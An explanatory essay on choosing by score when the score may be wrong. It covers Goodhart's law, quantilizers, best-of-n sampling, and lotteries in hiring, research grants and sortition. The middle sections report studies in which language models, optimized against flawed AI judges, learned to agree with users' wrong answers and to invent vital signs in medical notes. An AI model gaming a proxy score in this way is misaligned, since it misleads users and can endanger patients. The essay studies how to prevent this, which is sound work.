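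The disappointment doesn't harm the company here, since any other applicant would have done just as well. Selection does harm when the score overrates some people far more than others. Suppose one applicant in 100 writes in a style that the model overrates, and gets a score of 0.95 with a true chance of 0.20. Everyone else's score is accurate and equally likely to fall anywhere between 0.30 and 0.90.

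| Applicants in the pool | Chance that the pool includes an overrated applicant | Average true chance of the highest scorer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.60 |
| 10 | 10% | 0.78 |
| 100 | 63% | 0.45 |
| 1,000 | nearly 100% | 0.20 |

Picking the top scorer out of ten is much better than picking at random, but picking the top scorer out of 1,000 almost guarantees a bad hire. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure becomes less reliable once people use it as a target. People often cite the law when others change their behavior to suit a measure, as applicants might by copying the overrated style, but in the table selection causes the problem even though applicants don't change their behavior.

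A wrong score isn't always harmful, though. Wahi (2026) points out in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* that a score that is too high by the same amount for everyone still ranks them correctly. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) prove in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* that for a broad class of selection methods, true quality changes direction at most once as selection gets stricter. It can rise throughout, fall throughout, rise then fall as in the table, or fall then rise.

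### When correcting the score is enough

A company that understands the errors in its scores can correct them and doesn't need a lottery. Suppose applicants average 0.60. B scores 0.90 on a short test in which half the variation between people's scores is error, while C scores 0.80 on a long test with almost no error. The best estimate for B is 0.75, halfway back to the average, so the company should pick C. Likewise, a company that knew what a score of 0.95 meant in the example above could rank applicants with that score last.

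Such errors can be hard to find because a score can look accurate in ordinary checks. In *How to post-train on a surrogate*, Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026) studied a language model that answered trivia questions after a user had suggested a wrong answer. A second model, the judge, scored the answers and wrongly rewarded agreement with the user. The first model gave the wrong answer only 3.1% of the time, so the judge's error seldom mattered. But optimizing the first model for the judge's score would raise its error rate to 37.7%.

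The researchers then corrected the judge's scores on a sample of answers. After 256 random draws of the model's typical answers, the error rate after optimization was still above 33%, because the sample contained so few wrong answers. When they instead sampled answers that optimization could make common, 256 draws reduced the error rate to 2.1%.

They found a similar difference when a model wrote notes on medical appointments and the judge overrated notes with invented vital signs, such as a blood pressure nobody had measured. They revised the judge's instructions using eight graded notes. After training, the share of notes with three or more invented vital signs rose from 1.6% to 19.8% when the eight were typical notes, but fell to 1.0% when their method chose the eight. Another language model did the grading in place of physicians, so the test doesn't show how well the method works with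 expert reviewers.

### Drawing from a trusted distribution

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed the quantilizer for cases where nobody knows which options the score overrates. A quantilizer starts with a trusted distribution over actions, such as how likely a competent person is to take each one. It ranks the actions by the proxy objective, keeps the top fraction $q$, and draws one at random. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) describes this method as a compromise between a human and a maximizer.

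Let $D(a)$ be the probability of action $a$ under the trusted distribution. The actions the quantilizer keeps have a total probability of $q$, so it divides each one's probability by $q$ to make them add up to 1. (An action on the boundary may be only partly included.) Every action's new probability $Q(a)$ therefore satisfies

$$Q(a) \le \frac{D(a)}{q}$$

Now let $h(a)$ be the harm that the score leaves out, which is never negative. Multiplying both sides by $h(a)$ and adding up over all actions gives

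$$\sum_a Q(a)h(a) \;\le\; \frac{1}{q}\sum_a D(a)h(a)$$

The expected harm is at most $1/q$ times what it would be under the trusted distribution. The proof doesn't use the score, so the limit holds however badly the score is wrong.

Suppose a health agency divides home-care visits among districts, and its objective is to reduce hospital admissions. If it withdrew all visits from one remote district, some patients there would die before reaching a hospital, and admissions would fall. A committee of nurses and managers would choose this allocation once in 10,000 decisions. A program that picks the highest-scoring allocation might choose it every time. A quantilizer with $q = 0.01$, which draws at random from the highest-scoring 1% of allocations the committee might make, would choose it at most once in 100 decisions.

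The table assumes that the scores of the committee's plausible allocations follow a bell curve. The last column is the average score minus the expected harm, counting each disaster as a loss of 1,000 standard deviations of score.

| $q$ | Average score (standard deviations above the committee's average) | Highest possible chance of disaster | Guaranteed value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (copy the committee) | 0 | 0.01% | −0.10 |
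| 0.1 | 1.75 | 0.1% | 0.75 |
| 0.01 | 2.67 | 1% | −7.33 |
| 0.001 | 3.37 | 10% | −96.63 |

Each step down the table multiplies the possible risk by ten, while the gains in score get smaller. The best guarantee, about 0.90, comes from drawing from roughly the top fifth of allocations, which is far less selective than $q = 0.01$.

### In what sense is it optimal?

*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) sets out Taylor's optimality result and tests its assumptions. Suppose the agency knows the committee's average hidden harm but not which allocations cause it. In the worst case for any rule, all the harm comes from the allocation whose probability the rule raises most relative to the committee's, so the rule's guarantee depends only on the size of that relative increase.

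If the agency limits this increase to a factor of $1/q$, it gets the highest expected score by raising the probabilities of the highest-scoring allocations to the limit until those probabilities add up to 1. A quantilizer does this, so no other rule gets a higher expected score with an equally good guarantee against hidden harm.

This result requires a limit on how much the score can underrate an allocation. Carey shows that if hidden losses are limited but hidden benefits aren't, the best guarantee comes from either picking the highest score or copying the committee. Suppose a grant committee has a good record because it occasionally funds a brilliant project with a low score. Drawing only from high-scoring allocations would exclude those projects and could keep the committee's mistakes. If both losses and benefits are unlimited, only copying the committee offers any guarantee.

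A quantilizer suits the home-care agency, which fears a rare disaster that its score doesn't account for. It suits most hiring less well, because interviewing the wrong people does limited harm and an exceptional candidate can have a low score.

### Why not always take the 95th percentile?

If the danger is at the top of the ranking, the agency could take a good allocation that isn't the best. Suppose one of 10,000 equally plausible allocations is disastrous, and a fixed rule always takes the 500th from the top. If the disastrous allocation is equally likely to be anywhere in the ranking, the fixed rule and a quantilizer each have a one in 10,000 chance of choosing it. As in the averaging argument, the random draw has no advantage once the agency can put probabilities on where the danger is.

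The draw helps if the agency can't do that. If the disaster ranks 500th, the fixed rule chooses it every time, while a quantilizer with $q = 0.1$ chooses it once in 1,000 times. The quantilizer's limit is the same wherever the disaster ranks. Similarly, tossing a coin gives the best worst case (maximin) when a company doesn't know which of two applicants is stronger. This matters more if other people know the rule, because a contractor who wanted a particular allocation could adjust its details until it ranked 500th.

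Combining the score with a measure of how typical an allocation is doesn't remove the need for a random draw. Carey points out that a rule maximizing a weighted sum of the two still picks a single action. When there are very many possible actions, even a fairly typical one has a tiny probability under the trusted distribution, so always choosing it raises its probability enormously.

The agency could also draw from a band that excludes the very top, such as the 90th to the 99th percentile. The average score would be lower, but the chance of disaster would be zero if the disastrous allocation is in the top 1%, as it probably is in the home-care example. If the disastrous allocation is inside the band, excluding the top makes it slightly more likely, because a band with 9% of the distribution can raise an allocation's probability by a factor of about 11, instead of 10 for the whole top 10%.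 The trade is sensible for an agency that expects the worst errors to have the highest scores.

An agency that knew the distribution of errors could calculate the best percentile and always use it. But that percentile can depend heavily on how common extreme errors are, and an agency is unlikely to have much data on those.

### What the guarantee leaves out

A quantilizer's safety depends on how safe its trusted distribution is. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares quantilizing to picking at random from a large heap of apples with one rotten apple, then raises the question of where trusted distributions come from. The home-care agency would need to know that its committee makes a disastrous allocation only once in 10,000. If it reviewed 1,000 past allocations and found no disasters, it could be 95% confident only that the rate was below about 3 in 1,000. At that rate, the chance of disaster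 with $q = 0.01$ could be as high as 30%.

A predictable committee causes the opposite problem. If it would choose the same allocation 98% of the time, even a quantilizer with $q = 0.1$ would choose that allocation at least 80% of the time, so it could improve the score only slightly.

Harm also accumulates over repeated decisions. If the agency makes a new allocation every week with a 1% chance of disaster each time, it has a 41% chance of at least one disaster in a year, compared with 0.5% for the committee. The difference can be much larger when harm comes from a combination of decisions. Suppose the committee leaves a district without visits in one week out of ten, at random, and patients are in danger only after four such weeks in a row. The committee has a one in 10,000 chance of leaving out the district in all of any given four weeks. If leaving it out always improves the score, a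 quantilizer with $q = 0.1$ could do so every week, and patients would then certainly be in danger.

The agency could instead draw a whole four-week schedule from the top tenth of the committee's plausible schedules. The chance of danger would then be at most one in 1,000, but the score would improve less. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* adapts quantilization to choosing a policy when each decision affects the next situation. It treats the hidden harm as an unknown penalty in the objective.

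A draw can't correct an error that the trusted distribution and the score share. Wahi gives an example with five possible outputs, where a model produces the worst one half the time and its average true quality is 0.31. If the score overrates two rare, poor outputs, a quantilizer with $q = 0.2$ raises the average to 0.79. If the score instead overrates the worst output, the same quantilizer always chooses it, and the average falls to 0. Similarly, if a hiring committee and its model both undervalue the same group, a quantilizer may exclude that group even more often than the committee does.

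### Experiments on soft optimization

Direct tests of quantilizers are fairly old and small. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) used a simulated grid in which one tile had a reported reward of 1 but was worth nothing. An ordinary learning agent spent nearly all its time on that tile, while a quantilizing agent earned a much higher true reward. Carey tested quantilizers based on human play in three computer games, with proxies such as how far a walking figure leaned forward. They beat an agent that maximized the proxy in all three games, but clearly beat simple imitation in only one. They did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two, including the only game that met the conditions for Taylor's guarantee.

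More recent work tests a similar method called best-of-n sampling. A language model writes $n$ answers to a question, a scoring model rates them, and the system returns the highest scorer. The system can return an answer only if it is among the $n$ candidates, and the chance of that is at most $n$ times the model's chance of writing it in one attempt. Best-of-100 therefore has the same limit as a quantilizer with $q = 0.01$, although its last step is an ordinary argmax.

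Quality often falls as $n$ grows. *Evaluation of Best-of-N Sampling Strategies for Language Model Alignment* (2025) cites an earlier result in which answers got worse once $n$ passed 16. In that work, 25% of the human preference labels were wrong, about as many as in real data.

Soft best-of-n replaces the last step with a weighted lottery. If candidate $i$ has score $r_i$, its selection probability is

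$$p_i = \frac{e^{\lambda r_i}}{\sum_j e^{\lambda r_j}}$$

At $\lambda = 0$, every candidate has the same chance, and a very large $\lambda$ gives almost all the probability to the highest scorer. With scores of 0.95 and 0.85, the odds favor the higher scorer by about 2.7 to 1 at $\lambda = 10$ and 22,000 to 1 at $\lambda = 100$.

Khalaf and colleagues generated 60,000 answers to one prompt and made the score accurate except at the top, where a higher score meant a worse answer. Even when only the top 5% of answers were misscored this way, soft best-of-n with the best $\lambda$ improved true quality by about 10% over ordinary best-of-n, starting at about 50 candidates. They also trained small scoring models to imitate a larger one, which served as the true standard, and scored 12,600 answers to each of 800 prompts. Choosing a suitable $\lambda$ or a smaller $n$ avoided the decline in quality.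 When the score was misleading throughout, the best $\lambda$ was 0, which means ignoring the score.

These gains depend on the choice of $\lambda$, which Khalaf and colleagues set using a sample of true quality ratings. Ordinary best-of-n with a well-chosen $n$ also avoided much of the harm, so the results are stronger evidence for selecting less aggressively than for using a lottery at the last step.

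A deterministic adjustment can work well too. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, subtract a penalty from the score of any answer that looks unlike the model's typical answers, then pick the answer with the highest adjusted score. On grade-school math problems, the accuracy of ordinary best-of-n peaked at 79.3% and fell to 71.5% with 512 candidates. With the penalty, accuracy peaked at 82.6% and was still 81.1% with 512.

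On a harder set of varied problems, accuracy with 512 candidates was 1.7% using the score alone, 11.0% using the score with the penalty, and 22.1% using only the penalty. Ignoring the score worked best because it was so misleading. Yu and colleagues also criticize methods that keep the whole distribution of selected answers close to the original, because these methods limit how often unusual answers are selected, whether they are good or bad. The same criticism applies to quantilizers.

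### Penalties for departing from the original model

Developers often train a model to get higher scores while penalizing it for drifting from a reference policy, usually the model as it was before this training. The standard penalty uses the KL divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. If $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty, the best new policy gives action $a$ a probability proportional to

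$$D(a)\,e^{r(a)/\beta}$$

The new policy is still a weighted lottery, but unlike a quantilizer, it has no fixed limit on how much more likely an option can become than it was under the reference policy. *GARDO* (2025) notes that if two options are equally likely under the reference policy, their relative probability under the new one depends only on their proxy scores. At $\beta = 0.1$, an option that scores 0.5 higher becomes 148 times as likely as the other. In the trivia experiment, optimization with a KL penalty still raised the error rate to 37.7%. A quantilizer with $q = 0.5$ couldn't have raised it above 6.2%, twice the original rate.

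Results from actual training are also discouraging. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) compared penalty weights from 0.001 to 0.1 with no penalty. According to a stronger judge, the models exploited the original judge's errors to a similar extent in every case.

*Wrong the Same Way* (2026) describes a setting where training without the penalty already made such exploitation rarer. A strong penalty canceled that improvement and lowered accuracy from 0.978 to 0.821, because it pulled the model back toward its original mix of good and bad answers. *General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a more general explanation, that KL penalties limit real improvement as well as exploitation.

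### From answers to applicants

A lottery among people can use the same idea. Suppose 1,000 people apply for ten places, and the score badly overrates five of the ten highest scorers. Argmax accepts all five. A uniform lottery among the top 100 gives each of them a 10% chance, so on average it accepts 0.5 of those five. This lottery is a quantilizer with $q = 0.1$. Its trusted distribution is a uniform lottery among all 1,000 applicants, which gives each person a 1% chance.

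A lottery held only near the cutoff offers much less protection. If the organizer accepts the top eight and draws lots for the last two places, every overrated applicant in the top eight gets in. To protect against inflated top scores, the organizer must sometimes reject top scorers, including those who deserve their scores. That conflicts with ex post validity, which protects clearly stronger candidates. An organizer who doubts the top scores might reply that they aren't clear evidence of strength.

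The organizer may do better than either lottery by checking the people whom the score is about to favor. The work of Dandapanthula and colleagues suggests checking them instead of a random sample of applicants. Experts can't check every answer from a system that answers millions of questions, but a company can investigate ten finalists before it hires them.

Some methods that work for choosing among answers would be unfair for choosing among people. Penalizing an unfamiliar answer to a math problem harms nobody, but the same penalty in hiring would count against applicants with foreign degrees, career breaks or unusual jobs. Drawing only from allocations that a committee would typically make can have the same effect.

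The experiments also had a separate measure of true quality, which researchers used to choose how strongly to rely on the score. To do the same, the home-care agency would need a record of deaths at home. If it had one, it could add those deaths to its objective, and the disastrous allocation might no longer score highest.

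## How is a lottery built from scores, and what does it cost?

Whether the reason for a lottery is equal claims, a shared algorithm or a doubtful score, someone has to turn scores into selection probabilities. One of the simplest ways to use every score is the weighted lottery for the five job applicants, which draws names one at a time with chances proportional to the scores.

### Two conditions on the odds

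Jain and colleagues call this an iterative weighted selection. They set two conditions for it, both taken from Broome. In every round, a person with a stronger claim must have a better chance than a person with a weaker one, and anyone with any claim at all must have some chance. If $c_i$ is the strength of person $i$'s claim and $w_{i,t}$ is that person's chance of winning round $t$, then for everyone still in the draw

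$$c_i > c_j \;\Rightarrow\; w_{i,t} > w_{j,t} \qquad\qquad c_i > 0 \;\Rightarrow\; w_{i,t} > 0$$

A selection that meets both conditions is "Broome-fair." Argmax fails the second because it gives C, D and E no chance. It also fails the first because it treats D and E alike, although D's score is more than twice E's. A uniform lottery fails only the first.

Many sets of odds satisfy these conditions, including proportional odds and odds based on each score raised to the tenth power. Switching from proportional to tenth-power odds would raise the expected number of successes from 1.43 to 1.60, the same as in the partial lottery, and cut E's chance from one in five to about one in 14,000. Broome's own theory rules out tenth-power odds because it requires odds in proportion to claims, but the formal version allows them.

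Even the proportional draw isn't exactly proportional when there are several places. A's score is three times E's, but A's chance of getting one of the two places is only about 2.6 times E's, because A can't use a second win. An organizer who wants exact proportions can set the chances directly, at 0.55 for A and 0.18 for E. This works as long as nobody's chance would exceed 1.

The partial version limits the weighted draw to some of the places and to the people just below the top scorers. If B, C and D are in a draw for one place, their chances are 34.3%, 33.3% and 32.4%, and the expected total is 1.60, the same as with equal odds. The weights hardly matter when the scores are this close. The size of the draw matters more, and in Jain and colleagues' simulations the loss from randomizing grew faster than the size of the lottery.

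### Whom to randomize

Jain and colleagues tried randomizing among the people nearest the cutoff, who are the obvious candidates. Those people's scores may be more reliable than the scores of people further away, so the researchers also tried two methods that identify uncertainty directly.

One method trains 11 models, each on a random half of the training data, and uses a lottery when they disagree. Anyone all 11 models rank in the top $k$ gets a place. Those ranked there by only some of the models enter a draw for the remaining places, with odds based on the share of models that selected them. (The published pseudocode uses the scores as weights instead.) Unanimity gets rarer as the number of models grows, so the choice of 11 partly determines how many places go into the draw.

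The other method identifies outliers, people whose records are unlike those in the training data. It measures each person's average distance from the training records and compares it with the distances of a separate group held back for this purpose. In the main test it flagged about 20% of people. Any places that top-k selection would have given them went into a uniform lottery among everyone flagged.

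The test used records from 2003 on 78,294 unemployed people in Switzerland who had received no job-search help. Jain and colleagues trained models on 80% of the records and allocated places to a quarter of the people in the other 20%. They defined utility as the share of those selected who stayed out of work for at least a year. Since 44% of the whole group did, a uniform lottery would score about 44%.

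| Model | Places drawn by lot | People in the draw | Top-k | Randomizing by disagreement | Randomizing near the cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 14.0% | 6.8% | 63.1% | 62.9% | 62.8% |
| Random forest | 32.2% | 15.0% | 64.3% | 64.1% | 63.7% |
| Decision tree | 73.7% | 39.0% | 62.9% | 61.5% | 58.9% |

With the random forest, randomizing by disagreement allocated nearly a third of the places by lot and reduced the model's 20-point advantage over a uniform lottery by 0.2 percentage points, or about 1%. A draw of the same size near the cutoff reduced it by 0.6 points.

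Disagreement may have done better partly because its odds can vary more. People near a cutoff have similar scores, so they get similar chances, whereas support from the 11 models can range from one vote to ten. The votes also add information from 11 extra models. A fairer comparison would have included a deterministic rule that picked the people with the most votes. By the averaging argument, some rule of that kind should do at least as well as the draw.

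With the random forest, randomizing outliers put only 1% of the places into the draw but lowered utility from 64.4% to 64.0%. That is a loss of roughly 0.4 successes per place drawn, compared with about 0.02 when randomizing near the cutoff and 0.006 when randomizing by disagreement. Few of the people flagged as outliers had high scores, but the uniform lottery gave all of them the same chance.

Jain and colleagues suggest that the utility a lottery seems to give up may be illusory, because nobody is certain about the facts or the claims. This argument doesn't account for these losses, which they measured from what actually happened to people, but it could still hold if a year out of work is a poor measure of who should get help.

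The loss of utility is also not always small. When only 10% of people could be selected, randomizing the decision tree by disagreement cut utility from 69.5% to 64.6%, while a draw near the cutoff cut it only to 68.3%. In a task to predict income from American census data, a random forest scored 85.2% when the top quarter of people were selected. Randomizing by disagreement lowered this to 84.5%, randomizing near the cutoff to 81.6%, and randomizing outliers to 78.3%. An institution would need to run this kind of test on its own records before choosing a method.

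### Odds from the chance of being among the best

As in the résumé example, adding 30 points to every score still changes proportional odds. Singh, Kempe and Joachims (2021), in *Fairness in Ranking under Uncertainty*, avoid this problem by using only the order of candidates' merits. If the evidence gives someone a 30% chance of being among the best $k$, a fair ranking should put them in its top $k$ at least 30% of the time.

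The organizer needs a probability distribution for each person's merit. It then draws one value from each distribution and ranks people by those values. This is Thompson sampling again, used for fairness instead of learning. In the earlier case, B's chance of success was known to be 0.72 and C's was equally likely to be 0.45 or 0.95. Each would get an even chance at a single place, which would lower the expected number of successes by 0.01 compared with always choosing B.

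An institution can also ask for only part of this. A ranking is "φ-fair" if, for every person and every $k$,

$$P(\text{ranked in the top } k) \;\ge\; \varphi \cdot P(\text{truly among the best } k)$$

At $\varphi = 1$ the ranking is fully fair, and at $\varphi = 0$ the institution can use any ranking. For values in between, it could use the fair draw with probability $\varphi$ and the best ranking the rest of the time, but Singh and colleagues show that linear programming can find a mixture that loses less utility.

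They tested how much fairness reduces ranking quality by ranking sets of 40 movies from the same genre, using a tenth of the ratings in a public dataset to estimate how good each movie was. Full fairness lowered NDCG, a standard measure of ranking quality that gives most weight to the top positions, by less than one percentage point. The largest drop under any settings they tried was 2%, which they say the industry would consider substantial. They also built a paper recommender for KDD 2020, a data-mining conference, and gave half of its users fairer rankings. They conclude that the loss was small in the settings they studied.

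Ignoring the size of differences can lose much more merit than that. Suppose a job portal recommends one person. One candidate is known to have a merit of 1. In a less familiar group of ten, one candidate has a merit of 1.1 and the other nine have none, but the portal's data don't show which one is best. The known candidate is not the best, so a fully fair portal must pick one of the ten at random, for an expected merit of 0.11. If each candidate's chance were instead proportional to their expected merit, the known candidate would have a 48% chance, and the expected merit of the person recommended would be 0.53.

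Singh and colleagues use a case like this to argue in favor of their rule, because it gives the portal a strong reason to learn more about the unfamiliar group. That is a fair point, but until the portal learns more, nine out of ten of its recommendations are useless to the employer.

Under full fairness, the rule also limits a scientist with a 1% chance of doing the best work to a 1% chance of a grant, however valuable that work would be. Singh and colleagues reply that a funder who wants breakthroughs should define merit as the probability of producing one.

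### Lotteries in research funding

Research funders have used partial lotteries since 2013, when the Health Research Council of New Zealand started one. Fang and Casadevall made the best-known early argument for them in *Research Funding* (2016), writing that review panels can't rank proposals accurately enough to find the best ones. They proposed a "modified lottery," in which reviewers identify the strongest proposals and a draw decides which of those are funded.

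In the simplest design, the funder sets a minimum quality and draws lots among all the proposals that reach it. If the company with five applicants set a minimum score of 0.50, A, B, C and D would each have an even chance of a place. The expected number of successes would be 1.50, which is 0.12 lower than if the company chose the highest scores. That reduction is six times as large as under the partial lottery that accepts A outright.

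The Swiss National Science Foundation's method protects clearly strong proposals by drawing lots only among proposals whose quality interval includes the funding line. As Goldberg and colleagues describe it, the line is the $k$-th highest quality estimate, and proposals whose whole interval is above it get funding outright. With the intervals that MERIT used for the five applicants and two places, the line would be B's score of 0.72, and the method would produce the same partial lottery as MERIT.

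The size of the lottery depends heavily on how the funder builds the intervals. On the foundation's 2020 data, intervals from its statistical model put 3.7% of proposals into the draw. When Goldberg and colleagues instead let each missing review take any value on the scale, the share rose to 26.9%, and the rule accepted only 5.4% of proposals outright.

Both designs also have sharp cutoffs. Funders use these lotteries partly to make small differences in scores matter less, but a proposal just inside the pool can have an even chance of funding while one just outside it has none. In 2026, Goldberg and colleagues measured the effect of small score changes using data from two machine learning conferences and the Swiss foundation. They searched for the one-point change to a single review that most disrupted the lottery when 10% of candidates could win.

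| Data | Largest change in a candidate's chance, MERIT | Largest change, Swiss method |
|---|---|---|
| ICLR 2025 | 0.31 | 0.53 |
| NeurIPS 2024 | 0.32 | 0.63 |
| Swiss grant proposals | 0.47 | 0.92 |

These are the largest changes the researchers found, so a typical change would be smaller. The intervals also came from leaving out one reviewer at a time, and the foundation's own model might give steadier results. Picking the highest scores is no more stable by this measure, because a review that moves someone across the cutoff changes their chance of selection from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0. But a funder that adopts a lottery to avoid this instability may be disappointed by how much of it remains.

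### A slope instead of steps

Goldberg and colleagues' solution is the Clipped Linear Lottery, which replaces the steps with a slope:

1. Average each candidate's reviews to get a score $u_i$ between 0 and 1.
2. Multiply every score by the same slope $w$.
3. Add the same number $b$ to every result, then raise anything below 0 to 0 and lower anything above 1 to 1. Choose $b$ so that the final numbers add up to the number of places.
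4. Use these numbers as selection probabilities and draw the winners.

In symbols,

$$p_i = \min\{1,\, \max\{0,\; w u_i + b\}\}, \qquad \sum_i p_i = k$$

Goldberg and colleagues give an example with four candidates, two places and a slope of 2. The right value of $b$ is −0.6, and the selection probabilities are 0, 0.2, 0.8 and 1. The two middle candidates must therefore have scores of 0.4 and 0.7. The lottery loses 0.3 points of score when it selects the lower-scoring of these two, which happens with probability 0.2, so the expected loss is 0.06.

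Systematic sampling lays the probabilities end to end along a line and then picks exactly two winners, the strongest candidate and one of the middle two.

The slope determines how much the lottery costs. For the five job applicants and two places, it works out as follows:

| Slope | A | B | C | D | E | Expected successes | Loss compared with argmax | Guaranteed limit on the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
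| 0.5 | 0.52 | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.41 | 0.22 | 1.416 | 0.204 | 0.600 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0 | 1.562 | 0.058 | 0.150 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.43 | 0.33 | 0.23 | 0 | 1.604 | 0.016 | 0.060 |
| 20 | 1 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0 | 0 | 1.614 | 0.006 | 0.015 |

The last column comes from Goldberg and colleagues' regret bound. For $n$ candidates and $k$ places, whatever the scores are,

$$\text{expected loss} \;\le\; \frac{k\left(1 - k/n\right)}{4w}$$

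Doubling the slope halves this limit but also doubles how much a single review can affect a candidate's chance. If each candidate has $r$ reviews, changing one review by $\delta$ changes that candidate's chance by at most $w\delta/r$. The total change in everyone's chances can be up to twice that, because the number of places is fixed and one candidate's gain is a loss for others. With a slope of 5 and five reviews on a scale from 1 to 10, changing one review by one point changes a candidate's chance by at most 0.11.

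Goldberg and colleagues call this property smoothness, and they prove that no equally smooth rule can guarantee a much smaller loss. Unless the slope is very flat, the best possible limit on the loss is at least $1 - k/n$ times theirs. A better rule could therefore lower the limit by at most a tenth at a 10% acceptance rate, but might halve it at a 50% rate.

The row for a slope of 5 has the same chances as the best individually fair rule for these applicants, the one that limited differences in chances to five times the difference in scores. The two match because clipped linear odds are the best way to meet that condition, as Bairaktari and colleagues had already proved. The same rule therefore protects candidates both from small changes in their own reviews and from being treated very differently from similar candidates.

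A very smooth lottery, however, considerably lowers the expected score of the applicants it selects. With a slope of 0.5, the chances, taken together, are about as sensitive to a review as the average score is, which Goldberg and colleagues consider a natural standard. For the five applicants, this slope lowers the expected score even more than the weighted lottery does and gives A barely better than even odds.

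The design has some practical advantages over the Swiss method and MERIT. Adding places never lowers anyone's chance, and a funder can limit the number of people in the draw by choosing the flattest slope that keeps it within the limit. But smoothness conflicts with ex post validity, the requirement that a weaker candidate never win while a clearly stronger one loses. If the funder counts even tiny gaps as clear, it has to pick the highest scores, and a tiny change in a review can then reverse a decision. The two requirements are compatible if "clearly stronger" means a gap of more than $1/w$, where $w$ is the slope (0.2 at a slope of 5), because the stronger candidate is then certain to win or the weaker one has no chance.

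The main alternative is softmax, the weighted lottery that soft best-of-n uses to choose among answers. To pick several winners, the organizer draws one candidate with odds that grow exponentially with the score, removes that candidate and draws again. A funder can also make softmax as smooth as they like, but the guaranteed limit on its loss grows with the logarithm of the number of candidates. With 1,000 candidates, 100 places and the same smoothness guarantee, that limit is about 11 times the Clipped Linear Lottery's.

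That comparison is between guarantees, and the actual difference can be small. For the five applicants, softmax tuned to match a slope of 5 loses 0.021 expected successes instead of 0.016. In Goldberg and colleagues' tests on review data, softmax lost more at every level of smoothness they tried.

A follower of Broome might want softmax's guarantee that every candidate gets some chance and higher scorers get better odds. Softmax therefore meets both of Jain and colleagues' conditions, while the Clipped Linear Lottery meets them only among the people in the draw. Still, E's chance under the matching softmax is about one in 700, which is little acknowledgment of E's claim.

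### Time, diversity and quality

All of these losses are measured in score. Funders also hope that lotteries will save time and make awards more diverse, but there is little evidence on either.

The UK Metascience Unit, which Goldberg and colleagues quote, says panelists spend less time trying to separate similar proposals near the funding line because they can "agree to disagree." Several other funders give the same reason for using lotteries. This is plausible, but it is the funders' own account, and Goldberg and colleagues didn't study how lotteries affect reviewers. A draw at the end also can't save much time overall, because by then applicants have written every proposal and reviewers have read them.

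A German program held its lottery before peer review instead of after. Luebber, Krach and colleagues (2025), in *Lottery before peer review is associated with increased female representation*, studied Freiraum, which funds new approaches to university teaching. In 2022, Freiraum took full proposals until it had 600, then sent them to reviewers. In 2023 and 2024, applicants first submitted a description of at most 1,500 characters. A lottery selected about 500 applicants to write full proposals, and reviewers chose the winners from those.

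The 2024 lottery selected 500 of 5,792 eligible applicants to submit full proposals. Of these, 461 did so and 152 got funding. Applicants and their collaborators reported spending about 11 hours on a short description and 72 on a full proposal, and reviewers reported about 1.9 hours per review. With three reviews for each proposal, reviewing took roughly 2,600 hours. Reviewing full proposals from all 5,792 applicants would have taken about 33,000 hours.

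Luebber and colleagues estimate that the whole process cost €4.19 million in working time, 68% less than the €13.13 million it would have cost if applicants had gone straight to full proposals. Most of the saving came from full proposals that applicants didn't have to write. But the higher figure comes from a simulation based on a survey that asked applicants how confident they were that they would have submitted a full proposal anyway. Only about 16% of applicants started the survey, and the hours for full proposals come from 81 people.

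The share of women among applicants rose from 40.8% in 2022 to 44.7% and then 45.1% under the lottery. Among winners, it rose from 38.0% to 46.6% and then 47.4%. A lottery can't favor women once they have applied, so any effect on their share of applicants must come from who decides to apply. A short first step may attract people who can't spare 72 hours for a proposal that will probably fail.

The evidence for an effect on winners is weak. Luebber and colleagues used one-sided tests, which gave p-values of 0.047 and 0.043, and the usual two-sided tests would give about twice that. The earlier system was also unusual because it rewarded people who could submit quickly, and the program increased the number of reviewers per proposal when it introduced the lottery. The British Academy extended its own trial of partial randomization in 2025 after the diversity of its applicants and award holders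 increased, but this is also a before-and-after comparison, so something other than the lottery may have caused the increase.

There is even less evidence about the quality of the proposals. Freiraum's reviewers said the proposals were about as good as they had expected, with an average rating of 46 on a scale from 0 (worse than expected) to 100 (better). Luebber and colleagues weren't allowed to read the proposals, so they couldn't compare them with those from 2022.

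A lottery before review could greatly lower the quality of the winners if reviewers are good at judging proposals. Suppose the quality of proposals follows a bell curve and reviewers can rank them perfectly. The best 152 of all 5,792 proposals would average 2.3 standard deviations above the mean, while the best 152 of a random 461 would average 1.1. If reviewers' scores had a correlation of only 0.3 with true quality, the averages would be 0.7 and 0.3. The funder would still lose about half of the gain from review, but the loss would be about 0.4 standard deviations instead of 1.2.

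## How does sortition combine a lottery with optimization?

Sortition means choosing people for a public office or assembly by lot. Ancient Athens filled most of its offices this way, and common-law countries still summon jurors at random. Many governments now convene citizens' assemblies, in which randomly chosen residents hear from experts, discuss a question and recommend a policy. Two Irish assemblies led to the legalization of same-sex marriage and abortion, and Brussels and Paris have set up permanent assemblies.

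Organizers fill an assembly's scarce seats by lottery rather than by ranking the volunteers and taking the best. Many use software to optimize the lottery. It computes the fairest selection probabilities it can, then makes a draw that matches them.

### Arguments about sortition

One argument for sortition is equality. A lottery can give everyone the same chance of office, with no need for money, connections or a campaign. The social scientist Fredrik Engelstad considered this the strongest moral argument for sortition.

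A second argument is that lotteries are hard to capture. Nobody can bribe the members in advance because nobody knows who they will be, and officials can't fill the seats with friends, as in Stone's account of lotteries. *Sortition Can Help Cure What Ails Our Democracy* (Jacobin, 2025), by Terry Bouricius, proposes lawmaking bodies chosen by lot as a remedy for oligarchic politics.

The third argument is descriptive representation, meaning that the panel resembles the population. Its conclusions may then be close to what the public would think if everyone had time to study the question.

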